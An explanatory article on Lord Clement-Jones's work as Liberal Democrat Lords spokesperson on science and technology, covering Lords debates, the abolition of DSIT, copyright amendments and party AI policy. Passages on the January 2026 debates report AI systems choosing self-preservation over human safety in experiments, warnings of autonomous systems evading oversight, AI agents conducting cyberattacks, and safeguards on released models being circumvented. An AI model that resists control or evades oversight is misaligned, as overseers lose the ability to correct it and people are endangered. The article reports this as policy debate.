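# Lord Clement-Jones as Liberal Democrat Lords spokesperson for science, innovation and technology

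## The post and what it allows him to do

Tim Clement-Jones, formally Lord Clement-Jones, is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. He is his party's Lords spokesperson for science, innovation and technology, a brief that includes artificial intelligence. In this post, he speaks for the party on these subjects in the Lords, answering ministers and closing debates. The Liberal Democrats are a centrist party in opposition to the Labour government, which took office in July 2024.

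### The House of Lords and its life peers

Unlike the House of Commons, the House of Lords is unelected. Most of its members are life peers, whom the monarch appoints on the prime minister's advice and who cannot pass their seats on to their children. Some come through party lists, which the House of Lords (2021) describes as a way to top up each main party's numbers with people who should attend regularly and may take on front-bench work. Ministers and opposition spokespeople sit on the front benches. Clement-Jones became a life peer in 1998. *Lord Clement-Jones*, his profile on the parliamentary tracking site TheyWorkForYou, lists earlier spells as party spokesperson on older people, health and culture.

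According to a short official account accompanying an essay by McFall, then Lord Speaker (the chamber's presiding officer), members of the Lords revise bills, challenge ministers through questions and debates, and investigate policy in committees. They can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. Disputes with the Commons are usually over amendments. The Lords adds one, the Commons removes it or offers a milder alternative, and the bill goes back and forth until one side gives way.

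No party has a majority in the Lords. In June 2026, UK Parliament's *Lords membership* listed 246 Conservatives, 216 Labour peers, 156 crossbenchers (who belong to no party) and 74 Liberal Democrats, who made up fewer than one member in ten. Clement-Jones therefore cannot win a vote with his own party's support alone. The Liberal Democrats' web page *Liberal Democrat Peers* highlights 410 government defeats in the Lords between 2019 and 2024, but each one needed many votes from outside the party. A defeat in the Lords also only obliges ministers to think again.

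### What a spokesperson can do

The post rests mostly on custom. Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2015), a government answer republished from parliamentary records, explains that the standing orders do not define a second opposition party or give it speaking rights of its own. The procedural handbook does give "opposition front benches" some privileges, such as longer speeches and fixed places in the running order. Only the official opposition and the Liberal Democrats had enough people to shadow every government department, so in practice they shared these privileges.

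After a ministerial statement, the opposition front benches and the minister replying to them share 20 minutes before any backbencher speaks, according to the handbook chapter *Statements, questions and motions* (UK Parliament). Clement-Jones used this time on 16 June 2026 to respond to the government's statement on banning social media for under-16s. In debates, he sums up for the Liberal Democrats near the end, just before the minister speaks, which members call winding up. He did this in a debate on AI risks on 8 January 2026 and apologised that he had too little time to do it properly (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

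More of his work is on bills. Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones*, an archive of his speeches drawn from Hansard (the official record of debates), shows him speaking "on behalf of the Liberal Democrats" on 1 September 2026 about amendments that a minister had added to a cyber security bill only the week before. Six days later he moved an amendment to the same bill, following advice from the Lords committee that checks how much law-making power bills give ministers. The minister opposed it but said the government would consider the committee's recommendations before the bill's next stage, which is a fairly typical result. The brief also includes drier subjects. On 7 July 2026 he spoke on regulations about mobile roaming charges in Norway and Iceland, and on an order about directions to the telecoms regulator.

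The post does not entitle him to extra oral questions. Any peer may enter the ballot for these, held four weeks ahead, and no peer may table more than seven a year (plus up to four on topical matters). Each question gets ten minutes in all, and peers who follow up must keep to two points. A spokesperson who wants to press a minister on AI every week therefore relies heavily on follow-ups to other peers' questions.

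He has no department or civil servants. He cannot draft a regulation, order a test of an AI model or read the advice that officials give a minister. His speeches do not make Liberal Democrat policy, which the party's conference decides.

### The dates, and his counterpart in the Commons

According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, Clement-Jones was Liberal Democrat Lords Spokesperson (Digital) from 9 June 2017 to 19 February 2023, and took the science, innovation and technology post the next day. He became the Liberal Democrat shadow in the Lords to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) after the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set it up earlier that month. In a November 2023 speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *King’s Speech* (2023), he welcomed having a dedicated science and technology ministry.

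His counterpart in the Commons is Victoria Collins, MP for Harpenden and Berkhamsted since July 2024. UK Parliament's *Victoria Collins* still listed her as the party's science, innovation and technology spokesperson in August 2026. The two work together. A motion in the Liberal Democrats' *Conference Report Autumn 2025* (2025) mentions a letter they wrote to the Secretary of State about privacy and other problems with the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful internet content.

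### His other roles

Clement-Jones has held several roles on AI, but he speaks for the party only as its spokesperson. He chaired the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence from 29 June 2017, less than three weeks after he took the digital brief, until 13 March 2018. A select committee's members come from several parties and make recommendations jointly, so the committee's proposals are not automatically Liberal Democrat policy. OECD's *Tim Clement-Jones*, an undated biography that he supplied, also lists him as co-chair of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest, and they have no official powers.

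Outside Parliament, he has been a consultant to the law firm DLA Piper since 2018, and was previously a partner and its London managing partner, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones*. He advises the firm on AI policy and regulation, a subject on which he also questions ministers. Consolidate's *Lord Clement-Jones*, a copy of his entries in the Lords register of interests, also lists him as chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers and so has a stake in arguments over AI and copyright. It also records that a Dubai government AI centre and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for his flights and hotel when he went to Dubai in April 2025 to talk about AI regulation.

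Readers of Hansard can usually tell in what capacity Lord Clement-Jones is speaking. "On these Benches" means the Liberal Democrats. He was more explicit in July 2024, when he spoke as "the DSIT spokesperson on these Benches" (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, 2024). When he opens with "I declare an interest", he is disclosing his DLA Piper work, but he still speaks as a Liberal Democrat. He makes this disclosure often but not always. In AI exchanges in 2026, he opened with it on 4 June, 23 June, 16 July and 20 July, but not on 16 June, 9 July or 13 July.

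His roles overlap. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that on 29 January 2026 he declared the consultancy and, a few sentences later, reminded the House of what "our" AI Committee had recommended eight years before. He had signed the AI Red Lines initiative, an international call for agreed limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, in his own name, but he mentioned this while winding up for the party in the debate of 8 January.

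### The abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026 and announced almost at once that he would abolish DSIT. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government and had lost several digital teams to DSIT in 2024.

The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, divides the work among three departments:

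| Function | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |

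The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the most important body here for AI safety, and it tests advanced AI models. A minister told Parliament that its purpose was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it also develops ways to reduce them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The risks it studies include cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and AI systems that act on their own. It is not a regulator, and when a peer asked in October 2025 whether ministers would add binding regulatory functions to its advisory role, the reply stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

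The Commons had left for its summer recess when Burnham took office, so the Lords was the only chamber that could question a minister about the change. On 21 July Clement-Jones got a private notice question, the Lords procedure for urgent matters. Any peer may submit one by noon on the day (earlier when the House sits in the morning), and the Lord Speaker decides whether it is urgent and important enough to take. Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026) lists him as the asker and Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, a Cabinet Office minister, as the person answering. Westminster Brief's Hansard archive also attributes the follow-up question to him.

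He asked what the abolition would mean for the Institute (which he called by its old name), the Sovereign AI Fund, the Government Digital Service (which runs shared online services for government) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the main public funder of research). Anderson named none of them in the opening answer, recorded in Hansard's *Lords Chamber* (2026). Anderson said that science and technology were not "an isolated issue" and that the restructuring would lift AI to the centre of government.

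Clement-Jones then said he regretted the resignation of the science minister, Lord Vallance. He asked what assurance there was that the focus on science and technology would survive, particularly in developing digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run its important digital services without depending on foreign suppliers. He also asked which single department would be responsible for AI safety and regulation. Anderson replied that giving science and AI their own department had let other departments neglect them, and pointed to the new AI minister who would attend Cabinet. He did not name a department or address digital sovereignty.

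Anderson gave the specifics when other peers pressed for them. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher identified in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, warned that a reorganisation takes about 12 months, or three generations of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time). Anderson then said where each of the four bodies would go. The Institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, the Government Digital Service would go to DCMS, and the business department would take both UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund. UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion budget for 2026-27, and Anderson later assured a scientist peer that the money would continue to support basic research. These answers were useful, though a good part of them was already in a written statement the government had published the same day.

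The minister only partly answered the question of ownership. When a viscount returned to it late in the session, Anderson said that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would be responsible for "the co-ordination and ownership of AI policy". City AM reported that Narayan would serve in two departments at once. The fact sheet that followed on 22 July puts AI strategy and the Institute under the Cabinet Office but does not specify who regulates AI. Clement-Jones had asked about this in his second question, and the exchange had not settled it either.

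How much harm the break-up did is debatable. In Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, a fellow peer complained that technology firms had lost their one clear way into government, and that the Government Digital Service would struggle to impose standards on other departments from inside DCMS. The Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that most of the functions were returning to where they had been before 2023, but warned that such moves bring uncertainty and expense. Two weeks after the announcement, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026), the Commons science committee was still asking ministers where DSIT's teams would go. The committee took evidence on the abolition on 15 September.

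### His brief and title since July 2026

The work Clement-Jones shadows is now split between three departments. Each already had a Liberal Democrat Lords spokesperson on the party's December 2025 list: William Wallace for the Cabinet Office, Chris Fox for business and Jane Bonham-Carter for culture. So far Clement-Jones has continued to cover his subjects in their new departments. In September 2026 he was still handling the cyber security bill, and on 8 September he welcomed the return of data protection to DCMS before questioning the minister about it.

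*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, in the Liberal Democrats' papers for their autumn 2026 conference, calls him "Lords Spokesperson for Science and Innovation", without "Technology". The party was already using this shorter title in December 2025, seven months before DSIT was abolished, so the abolition does not explain the change. Parliament's page used the longer title in June 2026. Both titles refer to the same post, and the same conference papers keep "Technology" in Collins's title.

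## Questions, debates and amendments on AI in the Lords

Clement-Jones and the government disagree mainly about who should have to follow rules on AI. Ministers prefer point-of-use regulation, under which each sector's existing regulator oversees the AI used there and the model's developer faces no rules. Clement-Jones wants binding law that covers developers too. Labour promised some of this in its 2024 manifesto, and he has repeatedly asked ministers since then when they will deliver it.

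### Replying to a statement

On 16 January 2025 ministers presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan to the Lords in a statement. The plan covered computing power, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clement-Jones welcomed it but called it "a wish list rather than a plan at present", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In his reply, he asked where the public money would come from, whether new data centres would have their own renewable energy, and why a data bill then before Parliament weakened people's rights over automated decisions. He also complained that the police could not find a cloud supplier that guaranteed to store their records in the UK.

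Lord Vallance, then science minister, said that the programme was fully funded but would have to go through a spending review, and that citizens' rights needed proper protection. He did not mention the police or cloud storage. He also said that expert regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI at the point of use, while the government would place "binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models". A Conservative, Lord Markham, had asked when the government would introduce an AI bill, but Vallance gave no date.

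### Short oral questions

Clement-Jones's follow-ups to oral questions are narrower. On 5 June 2025 he asked about UK Sovereign AI, a new government unit that was meant to work with companies and give the country a stake in frontier AI. Ministers had promised details by spring. "By my calculation, spring is over," he said, and asked whether the unit could invest directly in companies, set up joint ventures or commit to buying products in advance. Vallance agreed that these were the right subjects but deferred the details until after the spending review (Parallel Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). By January 2026 the unit had backing of about £500 million. Clement-Jones raised the fund again in June 2026.

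On 3 September 2025 he suggested that open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and adapt, was a simpler route to sovereignty because British developers could build on them without paying the huge cost of training, and he asked whether the unit would support this. Vallance said openness would remain important, but the UK also needed partnerships to get access to existing models, as well as its own hardware, data and skills (Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025)). He made no specific commitment. His point about hardware and skills was reasonable, and a country that relies on open models still depends on somebody else to train and release them. Vallance also told another peer that the consultation on the AI bill would not come in September, and could not say when it would.

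### The AI risks debate of 8 January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened this debate by asking how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". The head of the domestic security service, MI5, had recently warned about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Debates of this kind end without a vote, so Clement-Jones, closing for his party, could only try to get commitments from the minister.

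He started with a case from September 2025, in which the AI company Anthropic detected what he described as the first documented large-scale cyber-espionage campaign to use agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks with little human direction). Then he turned to three well-known figures in the field:

- Yoshua Bengio, who had reported experiments in which AI systems chose their own preservation over human safety.
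- Stuart Russell, who describes a "control problem": how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves.
- Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argues that AI's tendency towards autonomy makes traditional ways of containing a technology inadequate.

He also cited the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which had reported that six in ten engineering employers already used AI but that 46% of senior management did not understand it.

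This evidence is uneven. The espionage case concerns people misusing AI, not AI escaping control. Bengio's examples do concern control, but they come from experiments, and Russell and Suleyman offered arguments rather than findings. The engineering figures are a stronger argument for better training than for a law on superintelligence. Events later in 2026 helped his case more. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes reports that agents from American AI companies carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada.

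Clement-Jones made three demands. First, he wanted binding legislation "with clear mandates, not advisory powers" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) or superintelligence, which would surpass them. He suggested basing the legislation on international technical standards for risk management, testing and transparency. Second, he wanted quicker training programmes, wider AI literacy and protection against people losing their skills. Third, he wanted a sustainability plan, since AI uses enormous amounts of energy but might, he said, help to cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030.

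He also wanted a wider definition of safety, covering financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks as well as physical harm. This helps to explain why he objected when ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He called the change inexplicable and said it muddled two distinct concepts. Security suggests attackers and misuse, but a chatbot could damage a lonely user's mental health without either. His definition would be difficult to put into law, though, because a regulator responsible for everything from reputational damage to superintelligence would have a vast remit.

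Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and that its alignment project would distribute up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable. He promised to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and hoped Clement-Jones would welcome this. He repeated that "most AI should be regulated at the point of use", and pointed to data protection law, equality law and the powers of Ofcom, the communications regulator, over some chatbots.

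Clement-Jones interrupted Leong to ask whether this approach was not "giving a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI has several levels, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He added that "AI is currently regulated at different user levels" (Parallel Parliament).

That is close to conceding the point, because Leong named no rule aimed at developers of general models and treated as undecided something Vallance had promised a year earlier. "Free pass" goes slightly too far, since Ofcom can act against a developer that offers a chatbot covered by the Online Safety Act. But the broader complaint has support elsewhere. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that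 deploy their systems, although those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.

Leong properly answered only one of the three demands, the one on skills. He offered no plan for binding legislation and no new definition of safety, though his remarks on chatbots and children touched on part of it. He said nothing about the Institute's name or AI's environmental impact, and mentioned energy only indirectly, by promising "gigawatts of capacity" for AI growth zones. He offered to write to peers whose questions he had not answered.

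### Superintelligence and the Council of Europe convention

Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Clement-Jones used his speech to argue against regulating AI at the point of use. He said this approach assumes that somebody can still control the tool, which would no longer be true once a system surpassed human intelligence in every domain. Sector-by-sector regulation would not work at that point, he argued, so effective rules have to apply while developers are building the system.

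The argument is strong if superintelligence is possible and hard to control, as many of the experts he cites believe. It applies less to today's recruitment software or medical devices, and a government could accept it while leaving those to sector regulators. Vallance took this position in principle in January 2025.

Clement-Jones said the AI Red Lines call, which he had joined, would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. He also described a campaign by the pressure group ControlAI to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and license advanced AI. This goes further than the binding legislation he requested on 8 January, although he did not say which of ControlAI's proposals he would adopt.

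Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent for international action. He said every country signed it within two years. It took effect in 1989, but not all countries had ratified it until 2009, and it dealt with chemicals that manufacturers could replace. His argument about domestic policy was stronger. He said Labour had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and peers had since seen "neither consultation nor draft legislation" (Parallel Parliament).

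On 3 February Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering Hunt's debate, had praised the convention for seeking a clear international baseline. "Fine words, my Lords," said Clement-Jones, who pointed out that the convention would bind the UK to make AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), Leong lists the international bodies that the government works with, including the Council of Europe, but gives no date. Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June, nearly two years after the UK had signed the convention.

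His other questions that summer were on the same theme. On 16 June he raised the AI Security Institute's testing of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. He said the Institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before their public launch, including weaknesses that could let people extract instructions for making dangerous substances, but they were released anyway. This illustrated the limits of an advisory body much better than any example he had used in January. On 16 July he asked whether ministers, who had followed Australia on social media for under-16s, would also follow it in adopting mandatory standards for AI (Westminster Brief).

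### Copyright and AI training

Amendments put more pressure on ministers than questions do, because peers can vote on them. The biggest AI dispute over amendments concerned the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025. AI companies train their models on huge quantities of text, images and music, and writers and artists said the companies were copying their work without permission or payment. The government was consulting on a copyright exception that would let developers use this material unless its owner opted out.

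Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, led the opposition. Clement-Jones supported her from the Liberal Democrat front bench, and repeatedly declared that he chaired the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, an interest he described as "more than merely formal". He argued that existing copyright law was clear enough, but that owners could not enforce it without knowing which works a developer had used. He said a duty to disclose this would help them without prejudging the consultation.

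The Lords first defeated the government on 28 January 2025, when peers passed one of Kidron's amendments by 145 votes to 126 (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). The Commons removed her proposals, and the bill began to move back and forth between the two Houses. According to UK Parliament, peers voted by 272 to 125 on 12 May for Amendment 49B, and a week later by 289 to 118 for a reworked version, 49D. Amendment 49B would have made ministers write transparency rules for AI developers. Developers would have had to identify the programs they used to collect material from the web, and keep records of where and when they gathered copyrighted work.

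Ministers objected that regulations would involve public spending, over which the Commons has the final say. Opposition also came from outside the government. Lord Tarassenko, who works on AI, worried about the effect on British start-ups. Kidron then asked for less in Amendment 49F, which required only a ministerial statement and a draft bill. Peers passed it on 2 June by 242 to 116 (UK Parliament). The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, told peers that both industries wanted "certainty, not constitutional crises" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). MPs rejected the amendment the next day by 317 to 185, according to Vaz (2025), and on 4 June the Lords insisted on it by 221 to 116.

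By then the Conservative front bench had said it would not keep sending the bill back, but 83 Conservative peers still voted with Kidron on 4 June (UK Parliament). Their support mattered a great deal. In January, Clement-Jones's own amendment to the same bill, on a subject other than AI, lost by 87 to 157, and only two Conservatives voted for it (UK Parliament).

The dispute ended on 11 June. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, proposed a last amendment that would have made developers identify the copyrighted works they used unless they had a licence. Clement-Jones promised to support it "to the hilt", but the bill passed without it. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) explains that the government instead had to produce an economic impact assessment and a report within nine months. It also agreed to give Parliament a progress statement within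 six months. Kidron led the campaign that won these small concessions, and nothing links them specifically to Clement-Jones.

### Amendment 111ZA on AI at work

Lord Clement-Jones moved his own Amendment 111ZA to the Employment Rights Bill on 21 July 2025, after proposing similar amendments at an earlier stage on 5 June. The official text, in UK Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill*, would have required employers to carry out a "workplace AI risk and impact assessment" before developing or introducing a system that might significantly affect recruitment, pay, the allocation of work, contracts or health. Employers would have had to record the system's purpose, how they measured its effects and how they would monitor the risks. They would also have had to review the assessment at least once a year, and sooner if the system changed substantially or unexpected risks appeared.

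The clause was fairly mild. It set no penalties and left enforcement to later guidance. It also did not require employers to consult their staff, although Clement-Jones said in the debate that employees should have a right to be consulted. He drew on work by the Trades Union Congress and the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, and cited estimates that AI could displace one to three million UK jobs.

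Jones replied that the government would consult on AI and surveillance at work "in due course" and was developing a tool to help businesses manage AI well. She said existing regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their own sectors. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who has long campaigned for AI regulation, had already objected that recruitment has no regulator of its own. He also complained that whenever peers tried to add AI rules to a sector-specific bill, ministers told them it was the wrong bill. Clement-Jones had made the same complaint in June. It is difficult to answer, because a government that wants to regulate AI sector by sector ought to welcome such amendments, or at least explain which bill would be the right one.

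He compared Jones's reply, which contained no timetable, to "a rather light snack" when he had expected a full meal, and said the government was allergic to anything with teeth. He then withdrew the amendment without a vote (Parallel Parliament's *46 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*). Peers often withdraw amendments when they mainly want a minister's answer on the record.

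### The government's position in December 2026

The change of prime minister and the abolition of DSIT did not produce an AI bill. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan (2026)). Narayan, the AI minister, was less definite in a letter to a Commons committee that month, saying he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)).

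At Labour's conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this overstated, because training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright but is unlikely to be a crime, and owners generally have to sue. To sue, they need to know what a developer copied, but ministers had refused in 2025 to make developers disclose this.

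On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI, including no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development or use.

Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons select committee chairs, on 30 November. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then set out four principles: humans must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should be a force for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*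 (2026) adds that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He also promised to pass the cyber security bill, which covers essential services and data centres. He announced no bill on frontier AI and, for now, is asking AI companies to be transparent rather than requiring them to be.

Most of what Clement-Jones has asked for therefore remains undone:

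| His demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding law on developers of the most powerful AI | No bill announced |
| More than advisory powers for the AI Security Institute | Still no statutory right of access to models |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety | Government rejected a ban in September |
| Ratification of the Council of Europe convention | No date announced |
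| Disclosure of copyrighted training material | Left out of the 2025 Act |
| Risk assessments for AI at work | Amendment withdrawn after a promise to consult |
| Better AI skills | Partly met: ministers raised the training target to 10 million workers |

Burnham's principles on human control and independent checks come closest to what Clement-Jones had been asking for in January. Burnham told MPs that his intervention came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and from the Institute's advice. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, thought the principles echoed its November report (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

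## The party's AI policy from its manifestos to the 2025 policy paper

Much of what Clement-Jones asks ministers for on AI is also Liberal Democrat policy, approved by the party's conference. That policy grew from a few lines about jobs in 2017 to a 15-page chapter by 2025, which included plans for a new regulator. Clement-Jones belonged to the group that wrote the chapter, but there is much less evidence that he contributed to the manifestos.

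### How the party makes policy

The Liberal Democrats' Federal Policy Committee begins a policy paper by appointing a working group and giving it a remit. The group consults people inside and outside the party, then drafts the paper. If the committee approves the draft for debate, members vote on it at the spring or autumn conference, where they can amend the motion that endorses it. *Science, Innovation & Technology* (Policy Paper 158, 2025) states that an approved paper becomes party policy on UK-wide and English matters, but that Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish party policy takes precedence in areas those parties control.

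Manifestos draw on these papers and can go through a similar process. In 2023 an 11-member manifesto working group chaired by Lord Newby drafted a shorter early version of the next manifesto for conference to debate. The group's membership list in the Liberal Democrats' *For a Fair Deal* does not include Clement-Jones.

Clement-Jones sat on the working group for Policy Paper 158 and spoke about the paper at conference, but neither role gave him the final say.

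Manifestos also influence policy papers. According to the party's 2024 consultation paper, *Science, Innovation and Technology*, the committee told the working group to build on the 2019 manifesto and two earlier policy papers. It also wanted up to three headline policies that would win votes. The group was supposed to finish in time for the autumn 2024 conference, but members did not debate its paper until spring 2025. The general election was held in July 2024, so the party had to write that year's manifesto before it had settled its AI policy.

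### The manifestos of 2017 and 2019

The Liberal Democrats' 2017 manifesto, *Change Britain's Future*, predates Clement-Jones's time as digital spokesperson, which began the day after that year's general election. In it, the party treated AI mainly as an economic change. Silicon UK quoted its warning that machine learning, AI and automation were "affecting the type and the scale of employment". The party proposed general economic policies in response, including £100 billion for infrastructure and an attempt to double the number of small businesses in the digital economy. It also promised a digital bill of rights and had plans for open data, according to UKAuthority's *LibDems promise investment to get public services online*.

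He took up that last idea the following year in an article for *The House*, a magazine about Parliament. Peers were about to debate the government's response to the report of the Lords AI committee, which he had chaired. In PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, he matched several of the committee's findings to positions his party already held. The committee expected people to need retraining throughout their lives, as the Liberal Democrats had long said. It wanted individuals to have more control over their data, which he linked to the party's Digital Bill of Rights. He also applied the party's priorities of diversity, inclusion and fairness to prejudice in automated systems.

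The article then set out five principles that the committee had suggested for a code covering AI in every sector:

- People should develop AI for the common good.
- AI should be intelligible and fair.
- People should keep their rights over their data and privacy.
- Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
- AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

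Near the end he wrote that "the Liberal Democrats demand better", echoing the title of the party's autumn policy paper, *Demand Better* (2018). The article is good evidence that he promoted the digital bill of rights and the party's position on retraining. He was careful not to suggest that the committee had endorsed either as Liberal Democrat policy.

The Liberal Democrats' 2019 election manifesto, *Stop Brexit and Build a Brighter Future*, promised the party's own code, a "Lovelace Code of Ethics", to make the use of AI and personal data unbiased, transparent, accurate and respectful of privacy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, would be able to "call in" products that seemed to break the code, and all courses on digital technology would have to teach it. Companies with the highest ethical standards could earn a kitemark. A citizens' assembly would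 decide when the government could properly use algorithms to make decisions. People whose jobs were affected by automation could retrain using a "Skills Wallet" worth £10,000.

This was a big step from 2017, though the party did not explain what the Centre could do about a product after calling it in. The Centre's power to investigate would be of little use if it could not order changes.

The Lovelace Code looks a lot like the code that Clement-Jones's committee had recommended, and he was the party's digital spokesperson in the Lords when the manifesto came out. He may well have suggested it. But the committee's report was public, so anybody drafting the manifesto could have borrowed from it, and there is no evidence that he wrote this pledge or any other.

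### The 2024 manifesto

The business chapter of the 2023 draft had only one line on AI, an ambition to make the UK a world leader in ethical technology. By June 2024 the Liberal Democrats (2024) had added a promise of a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework" for AI. The framework would encourage innovation while giving businesses certainty, make public bodies accountable for the AI they used, and ensure that the use of AI and personal data was "unbiased, transparent and accurate". That last phrase comes almost directly from the Lovelace Code, but the party dropped the code's name from these pledges, along with the call-in power and the kitemark.

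The other main addition was a call for the UK to join the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the US and the EU, and to agree common standards with other countries for assessing, testing, monitoring and auditing AI. Withers' *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* also noted a pledge of legally binding rules for biometric surveillance, including facial recognition, but the law firm found nothing specific on AI at work. Clement-Jones therefore went further than his party's most recent election manifesto when he proposed compulsory risk assessments for employers in 2025.

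Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) reported that AI featured prominently in the manifesto, but UKTN (2024) pointed out that the party had not explained how its framework would work. "Cross-sectoral" might mean a new regulator for all AI, or only common principles for the existing regulators. The Conservative government was already doing the second, as Pinsent Masons (2024) explained in a comparison of the parties' plans. The Liberal Democrats had not decided between the two, and in their consultation that spring they were still asking members whether the UK should have a single AI regulator.

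There is no evidence that Clement-Jones drafted the 2024 AI pledges or that the manifesto group consulted him, although it may have. He had been science, innovation and technology spokesperson for more than a year by then.

### Policy Paper 158

Policy Paper 158 finally committed the party to one overall system with a lead regulator, modelled on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics and research on human embryos. The paper praised the HFEA for combining inspection and enforcement with regular consultation, and for adapting quickly when the science changed. The comparison makes some sense, because both fields move fast and raise ethical questions that scientists cannot settle alone. But the HFEA deals with a fairly small number of clinics and laboratories, whereas AI is used across the whole economy. The paper did not explain how the lead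 regulator would share this work with existing regulators such as Ofcom, or what it would cost.

The new regulator would oversee legally binding standards for the ethical design, risk assessment, testing and audit of AI systems. These standards are the clearest difference from the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use, since design and much testing happen before anybody uses a system. They also meant that party policy firmly supported Clement-Jones when he asked for binding legislation in the Lords.

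The Lovelace Code returned in a narrower form, applying to developers above a certain size or those whose systems had high-risk capabilities or uses. The working group compared it to the Hippocratic Oath. Firms of a certain size, those in high-risk areas and those developing AI with dangerous capabilities would also need an AI officer, an idea from the Law Society. The officer would need technical and legal knowledge, and would advise the board on present and future risks. The party did not say how large a firm had to be, or which capabilities counted as dangerous.

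#### Red lines and individual rights

The party promised to consult widely on what AI systems should aim to do and which tasks they should never perform. Its example of a red line was that a human judge or jury must decide criminal and civil cases. That red line is more modest than the international ones on superintelligence that Clement-Jones later supported in the Lords. The AI chapter does not mention superintelligence, and the working group gave far more space to bias, copyright and public trust than to the possibility of losing control of AI.

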